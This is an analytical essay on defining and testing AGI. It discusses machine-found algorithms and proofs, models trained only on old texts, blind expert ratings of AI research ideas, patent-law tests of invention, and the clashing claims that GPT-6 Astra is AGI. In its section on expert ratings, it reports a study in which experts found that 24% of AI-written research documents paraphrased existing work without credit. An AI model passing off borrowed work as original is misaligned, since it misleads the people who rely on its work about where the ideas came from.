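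The 3SUM result matters a great deal to theorists, many of whom had proved other problems hard by assuming that 3SUM was hard. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, says these lower bounds are now "vacuous" and thinks that every problem they covered may have a faster method. By mid-November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had a different method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain. When other experts change what they work on because of a result, that is fairly good evidence that the result matters, whether or not they admire the machine.

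### Who gets the credit

Researchers have credited the 3SUM algorithm in three ways. Alman and Vassilevska Williams name Claude as its discoverer, Chan and colleagues name Anthropic, and Fischer writes that Alman and Vassilevska Williams "gave" the algorithm. Fischer follows the usual convention of citing a paper by its authors, but anyone counting machine inventions from such citations would miss this one.

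The two authors simplified and strengthened the algorithm, extended it to more problems and made it readable. They had previously tried approaches like Claude's with other identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams had long recommended the approach to her students, one of whom wrote up his unsuccessful attempts in 2023 but never published them.

She later ran an informal experiment to test how much that write-up helped. She gave it, along with Coppersmith's paper and one other, to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. With two requests each, Fable took about 50 minutes to produce an algorithm that was enough to solve 3SUM, and Opus took a little over an hour. Without the write-up, both models failed at the first step in all three attempts. She ran the version with the write-up only once per model, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that these models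 needed the human idea.

The unreleased model that made the discovery did not. Anthropic had given it a cryptography task, and it found the algorithm without human input. It may therefore have thought of an approach that was new to it but that a few people already knew, and then taken the step they had missed.

Human inventors depend on earlier work, as Turing pointed out in his reply to Lovelace, so the objection that credit belongs to everyone whose work the model had read would apply to them too. If a doctoral student had noticed that Schönhage's identity made the approach work, her colleagues would have credited her with the theorem, and she would have thanked her supervisor for the approach. It seems fair to apply the same standard to a machine. But the student would also have to cite her sources, and OpenAI's Yang–Mills submission fell short of that requirement.

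Inventing also includes choosing the problem. People posed all the problems in the table, so none of these results meets Hassabis's demand for new conjectures. The 3SUM case comes a little closer, since nobody had assigned that problem to the model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that algorithms have in some cases formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. It doesn't describe any single result from this early period as a world-beating breakthrough.

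Companies also choose which results to announce. When OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried others "without success", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Solving ten problems out of 20 would imply much greater ability than solving ten out of 2,000. In a fair test of invention, companies would fix the list of problems beforehand and publish their failures.

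### Models that have read only old texts

The Einstein test needs a model trained only on texts from before a discovery, and a few teams have built such models.

In late 2025 researchers in Zurich announced a family of small models called Ranke-4B, each trained on texts from before a certain year, the earliest of them 1913. They mainly wanted to study how people of the time wrote and thought. In 2026 another team, which included the former OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, released a larger model called talkie, trained on texts from before 1931. The team showed it a few examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, and asked it to write new ones. It managed only very simple ones. For example, when given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That is a new idea for a model that has never read about computers,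 but a much simpler one than relativity.

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training data. A library may record a 1960 reprint under the date of the original, and the reprint may have a modern introduction. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Even a tiny leak can ruin the test. If a model trains on 100 billion words and one word in a million comes from a misdated book, its training data includes 100,000 words from after the cut-off, which is enough for a textbook on relativity. Developers may also use a modern model to train the old one to hold a conversation, which can pass on some modern knowledge.

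Examiners can avoid old texts by using discoveries that nobody has published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 such findings from other physicists. Each was a real result that would take a leading researcher about a day. GPT-6 Astra appeared to get nearly 90% right. The examiners then showed it the official solutions to the rest and, after reading its objections, agreed that several of those solutions were wrong. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50, at less than $3 per correct answer.

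The answers were never online, so Astra can't have remembered them. This makes it better evidence of original reasoning than a model trained on old books can easily provide. But physicists had chosen the problems and knew that each had an answer, whereas Einstein had to choose his own problems without knowing whether they could be solved. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version, because people had already contributed the hardest well-defined calculations they could.

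### Asking experts to rate ideas

A different approach is to have experts judge a machine's ideas without knowing where they came from. In 2024, Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research proposals, a language model wrote others on the same topics, and reviewers scored them all blind. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the people's 4.84.

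The Stanford team then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned proposals to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing who had thought of the idea. Scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. A proposal can sound original because it is untried, and a reader may not see that the reason it is untried is that it doesn't work.

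Experts can also mistake an idea for a new one when they don't know its source. In a 2025 study by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science, 13 experts searched specifically for the origins of 50 research documents written by AI. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. Reviewers who are asked only how novel a proposal seems have little reason to search that hard.

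The models in these studies are now far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what machines could do by late 2026, although the weaknesses of the method remain. *IdeaTaste* avoids one of them by comparing newer models' proposals with papers that people later wrote. But a machine scores well on this comparison by anticipating what people would do, and the most original idea might be one that nobody else would have had.

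### What a patent examiner would look for

For centuries, patent examiners have had to decide what counts as an invention. In the United States, an invention is novel unless a single earlier source discloses all of it. Its differences from earlier work must also not have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. How the inventor arrived at it makes no difference. This approach is more sensible than the Lovelace Test, under which a machine can lose credit merely because its designers understand it.

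Mathematical theorems can't be patented, but patent law's test of obviousness is still useful for judging them. American courts count it in an inventor's favour if others tried and failed, or if experts thought the invention impossible. Both were true of 3SUM and of a result about multiplying square matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is 9/4.

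On the other hand, the US Supreme Court held in 2007 that an invention may be obvious if it was "obvious to try" because the field had only a few known options. Whether trying Schönhage's identity was obvious depends on what the imaginary person of ordinary skill has read. Someone who had read the student's 2023 write-up might have thought it was the natural next step, but someone who knew only the published literature probably would not.

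Whether an invention is obvious also depends on that person's tools. If every ordinary researcher has a model that can finish a half-developed idea in an hour, far more becomes obvious, and a machine that made the same discoveries every year would seem less inventive each time. A test of AGI would therefore have to specify which year's researchers and tools are the standard, just as a job test has to specify which year's list of jobs it uses.

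Patent law is much less helpful on whether a machine can be the inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, because both countries' laws require an inventor to be a person. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine the merits of applications.

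The American and British courts interpreted statutes written for people, who can own property and sign contracts. They did not have to decide whether DABUS had actually invented anything. A definition of AGI that required a machine to be a legal inventor would mistakenly test its legal status instead of its ability, as would one that required it to sign a company's accounts.

### When checking takes an experiment

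Most inventions are much harder to check for correctness than theorems are. Theoretical physics is an intermediate case. Sous (2026) argues in *Is Physics Dead?* that the hardest part is usually deciding which calculation matters. In 1983, for instance, Robert Laughlin could not calculate how a vast number of interacting electrons behave in a strong magnetic field, so he guessed a formula with the right symmetry. The guess was correct and won him a Nobel Prize. He could not have confirmed it with Lean, because only experiments could show whether the formula described real electrons. Raju's 50 problems, by contrast, already specified which calculation to do.

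A machine can be wrongly credited with a discovery when software also checks the results. In 2023 researchers at a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that an automated system called A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues went through the data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The software had mistaken these for the predicted compounds, in which the atoms have an orderly arrangement.

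A-Lab's makers replied that their main aim was to show that a machine could run the whole process. That was a real achievement, but it leaves open whether the machine invented anything. A mistake of this kind can only be in the statement of the theorem in mathematics, but in chemistry it can also be in the sample, the measurement or the interpretation.

Drugs take much longer to check. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced cases. The company used AI both to pick the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so some of the difference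 could easily be luck. The drug is now in Phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval.

Even if the drug works, Insilico's chemists will share the credit because they made and tested the candidate molecules. The software behind the drug dates from around 2020. By the time doctors know whether a drug works, the machine that helped design it is long out of date, so medical results will always understate what the newest machines can invent. Mathematical results have the opposite bias, because a computer can check an answer quickly and developers can train a model on millions of checked answers. Proving famous conjectures shows that a machine can invent where answers are quick to check, but only years of trials can establish whether it could do the same in medicine.

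## Whether the three conditions belong together, tested on one model

A tester applying the three-part definition has to judge separately whether a model can do every job, improve itself and invent, and needs a way to combine the three results. The first difficulty is that the conditions overlap.

### All jobs or most jobs

AI research and inventing are both jobs, so a machine that could do every job could do them too. The other two conditions therefore seem to add almost nothing.

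The three conditions don't overlap perfectly. If machines did every job in an AI laboratory as well as the current staff, AI would improve at about the current pace, so doing all jobs doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. Some inventions also come from people whose job is something else. Einstein was a patent examiner when he published special relativity in 1905, and a machine could have done that job as well as he did without discovering anything.

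If the definition requires only "most jobs", the other conditions matter much more. Suppose an economy has 1,000 occupations and "most" means 90% of them. A machine could pass while failing at 100 occupations, including AI researcher, engineer and every kind of scientist. Requiring self-improvement and invention would rule this machine out.

The better definition is probably "most jobs, including physical ones", plus self-improvement and invention. It keeps everything the proposal seems meant to capture, and one obscure occupation can't permanently keep a system from qualifying. Someone who prefers "all jobs" could reasonably say that testers can use the two extra conditions to decide which jobs to check first.

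### Passing, failing and partial scores

If a definition of AGI combines several conditions, a machine must meet all of them, including the one that is hardest to measure. Suppose a machine has done every job on a fixed list and has built its own successor as well as human researchers could, but its only invention is an alloy that an obscure journal may have described in 1974. Under the definition, the machine is AGI only if the journal did not describe the alloy.

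Failure is much easier to establish, because one clear failure is enough. If the same machine couldn't repair a tap, it would fail the condition of doing every job, and there would be no need to look up the journal.

The definition also gives no partial score. A machine that meets two conditions and nearly meets the third fails, just as a machine that meets none does. Measuring progress requires an added rule for weighting the parts. *A Definition of AGI* has such a rule, counting each of its ten abilities as a tenth of the total score.

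The way the three scores are combined can decide whether a machine counts as AGI. Suppose a machine scores 90 for jobs, 30 for self-improvement and 60 for invention. With equal weights, its average is 60. If jobs count for 80% and the other conditions for 10% each, its average is 81. With a pass mark of 75, the machine is AGI only under the second set of weights. If the jobs score already includes the work of AI researchers, a separate score for self-improvement counts the same ability twice.

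### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

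Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) observes that he left out Brockman's hedge. Huang also mentioned the hardware. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and had 400,000 more coming.

Huang's grounds have changed. In 2024 he said machines might reach AGI within five years if it meant passing almost any exam written for people, according to Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). In March 2026 he said on a podcast that AGI had already been achieved, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia profits if customers believe that more chips produce more intelligence, which is a good reason to want a test that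 Huang did not choose, though it doesn't make him wrong.

AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, so nobody can show that either claim is false. Brockman's claim is especially hard to test because it is about an era. Bauschard (2026) explains it in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* by comparing it to the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked most of what phones do now. An AGI era could likewise have begun even if Astra isn't AGI.

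Financial markets hardly reacted. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should reflect it, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. But interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be wrong or may think that a machine can be AGI without transforming the economy.

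### Astra against the proposed tests

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests of AGI that researchers had proposed. It found that none was generally accepted, and it had no Astra results for several of them. For Turing's conversation test, for example, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

Astra's available scores varied widely. It got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. On AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office procedures, it got 41.4%. Huxiu concludes that Astra does best when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails at long, vague tasks. That fits Epoch's trials on its own jobs, but the percentages alone don't prove it, because one benchmark may be harder than another. Without human scores, nobody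 can tell whether 41.4% is poor.

### The ten tasks

A more demanding test comes from a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be "strong evidence" of generality. Gary Marcus is the critic who was pleased by Astra's symbolic descriptions of games. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was more optimistic about AI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They chose tasks at three levels:

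- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and explain its plot; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most accomplished people:** write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check.

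A machine that did everything on the first two levels would complete only six tasks, so it would also need two from the third. Hardly any human could do that. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consulting firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Forrester also accuses Marcus of raising the standard for AGI, since he helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets it at the level of a well-educated adult.

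The accusation is partly unfair, because the bet is older than that definition and much older than Astra. Marcus and Brundage also presented eight successes as strong evidence for generality, without saying that a machine with only six lacks it. The tasks are therefore a good way to confirm an impressive claim of generality, but failing some of them does little to refute a modest one.

After Astra's release, Marcus wrote in a comment quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He may have understated what models could already do. Astra's full score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that it was close on video games, although those games are much simpler than most that people buy. It had also converted a major proof into checkable form, but the suggested trial for that task requires the machine to get all of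 20 papers from different areas of mathematics right.

### Sceptics and early believers

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". The robot trials suggest he is right if physical tasks count. Walsh also doubts there will ever be a single test of AGI, because of the word "general".

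Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the magazine that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But her premise doesn't support that conclusion, because without an adequate definition nobody can show whether Astra is AGI or not.

Bauschard, who writes about education, assessed Astra against several definitions and called it "Proto-AGI". He thought the public evidence did not show open-ended invention or robust human-level ability across real life. This is a sensible summary of the evidence, but there is no test for "Proto-AGI" either.

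Forrester did have a definition, published in August 2025, and it concluded that AGI was here. Its definition also joins three conditions, requiring software to teach itself new skills, collaborate, and build software tools, all while pursuing goals across different domains. Forrester thought Astra clearly met the tools condition, because it wrote its own code libraries while playing unfamiliar games, but only just met the learning condition, because it forgot what it had learned after each session. Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg".

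Forrester could still say yes because it divides AGI into four stages, and the lowest requires only that a system be effective "within a specific domain" under close supervision. A system can therefore qualify before it meets every requirement, which the three-part definition doesn't allow. But a system that works in only one domain isn't general in any ordinary sense, so the first stage drops generality, the main requirement of the full definition.

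The view at the other extreme is that Astra's release was no milestone because AGI already existed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 essay. Musser explains that their main evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas adds that people can ask a model for an open-ended range of things, and that models now use other software for tasks they do poorly.

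This view fits the word "general" well. But GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, scored zero for storing memories in the ten-ability test, while even a six-year-old can remember what happened yesterday. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were probably right that something general had arrived, but the models of 2023 were far from being "about as broad as a person".

### One model, nine verdicts

The verdict on Astra depends on the definition. The table applies to the model that OpenAI released in September.

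| Definition or test | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Deciding evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, like earlier language models | It does many things nobody directly trained it to do | Nothing |
| Forrester | Yes, at the lowest of four stages | It wrote its own tools during unfamiliar games | Lasting memory and reliable collaboration |
| *Levels of AGI* | Yes, at the Emerging level or higher | ChatGPT already had that rating in 2023 | A standard set of tasks for the higher levels |
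| *A Definition of AGI* | Unknown | Its website gives no scores for Astra | Scores for all ten abilities, especially memory storage |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | A full score on short games, with an adapted scaffold | Evidence of learning over months, and of invention |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not shown | Weak results on office procedures and with robots | Tests of whole jobs |
| Marcus and Brundage | Not shown | Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks | A trial of the tasks |
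| The Einstein test | The test can't be used | Astra has read about relativity | A similar model trained only on old texts |
| Three-part definition | No | It fails most trials with real robots | Most physical jobs, and AI research without human direction |

Most of the open verdicts on Astra are open because nobody has run the right test. The three-part definition gives the only clear "no", because clearly failing one condition is enough. GPT-6.2 Astra would also get a "no", as it still failed more than half of XDOF's trials with real robots.

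### Which system is on trial

A claim about AGI could be about a model, a model with its scaffold, a team of agents, or everything a company has built, including what it hasn't released. Brockman and Huang both spoke of Astra as though it were one thing.

A model without a scaffold can only produce output in response to input, so it can't do a job. Even Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3, which Huxiu describes as closer to the model's own ability, depended on software that carried the model's notes from one step to the next. It therefore seems fair to judge a model together with its scaffold, as long as the company chooses the scaffold before the test and uses it unchanged for every kind of task.

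Marcus and Brundage allow some adjustment for each task but rule out using ten completely separate systems. They suggest a limit of about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. This limit is generous but defensible for ten tasks, since people also need training for new work. It would not suit a job test, because a machine that needed ten weeks of an engineer's help for each of 1,000 occupations would require about 200 years of engineering and could hardly be called general.

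If fifty copies of a model work as a team of agents, the fair comparison is with fifty people, because fifty engineers can design a bridge that none of them could design alone. The team's success is evidence of the model's ability if the model divided up the work and combined the results, but if a person did that, some of the credit goes to that person.

OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem shows why unreleased systems need to be assessed separately. According to AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Because OpenAI announced the proof within days of the claims about Astra, a reader could easily have taken it as evidence for them. Formalising a long proof is difficult, because the machine has to fill in every step that the original leaves out, but it is different from finding the proof, so this result counts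 towards the internal model's ability to invent and not Astra's.

AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done, which is a particular risk when a definition has several conditions. A company might have one machine that does most jobs, another that runs its AI research and a third that makes discoveries. None of them would meet the three-part definition, yet the company could do nearly everything that makes people care about AGI. That company is about as important to a regulator as one with a single machine that does all three, but the difference is essential to someone asking whether a generally intelligent machine exists.

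### Scoring the definitions

If definitions disagree this much about one model, it would help to know which are fit to settle a dispute. Aguilera Briones scores them as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Test:** whether competent people could agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** whether the definition requires ability in very different fields, which nobody can change after seeing how a system performs.
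- **Autonomy:** whether it states if the machine must act on its own. A definition can score high by saying that prompted work is enough, as long as it says so.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or standard the machine must match.
- **Stability:** whether a result will mean the same thing in later years.

Aguilera Briones chose one example of each main approach. The first row below combines common claims, and the others are published definitions.

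| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

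No definition scores high on stability. Chollet's gets only a partial score because his colleagues replaced the first ARC-AGI benchmark with a harder one, so results on the two can't be compared directly. The view that no definition will work scores low on the first criterion and gets no score on the rest.

Aguilera Briones does not add the scores up, because a total would hide the differences. A separate, unscored audit covers who controls a definition and who gains from it. The scores measure only how well a definition settles public disputes, so a low score doesn't mean the definition is wrong about intelligence.

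Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring. The table is one careful reader's judgement until others use the published rules to check whether they reach the same scores.

Aguilera Briones did not score the three-part definition, so the scores below are a new application of the published rules. Like the original scores, they have the weakness of coming from a single scorer.

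| Criterion | Score | Reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Partial | Some failures are obvious, but there is no procedure for confirming a pass | A written test for each condition |
| Breadth | Partial | "All jobs" is very broad, but the list of jobs keeps changing | A list frozen in a stated year |
| Autonomy | Partial | "Improve itself" suggests working without people, but the definition doesn't say how much help is allowed | A limit on human help |
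| Comparison | Low | It doesn't say whose work the machine must match, or to whom an invention must be new | A named comparison group for each condition |
| Stability | Low | People could decide what counts as an invention after seeing the result | Fixed rules, with a record of every change |

The breadth score is the most debatable. Someone could reasonably call it high, because a company can't pick favourable jobs when the definition requires every job.

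The three-part definition demands much more than OpenAI's Charter, but on these scores it is worse at settling disputes, partly because of its extra conditions. The Charter at least compares machines with people at work, whereas "invent" comes with no comparison. The audit would also show that nobody has the authority to certify a pass, hear an appeal or revise the wording.

All five changes are possible. They would make the definition longer and much more expensive to apply, but no easier for a machine to meet. A tester would need a frozen list of occupations, skilled people to control the same robots, a matched team of AI researchers and a panel to search for earlier versions of each invention.
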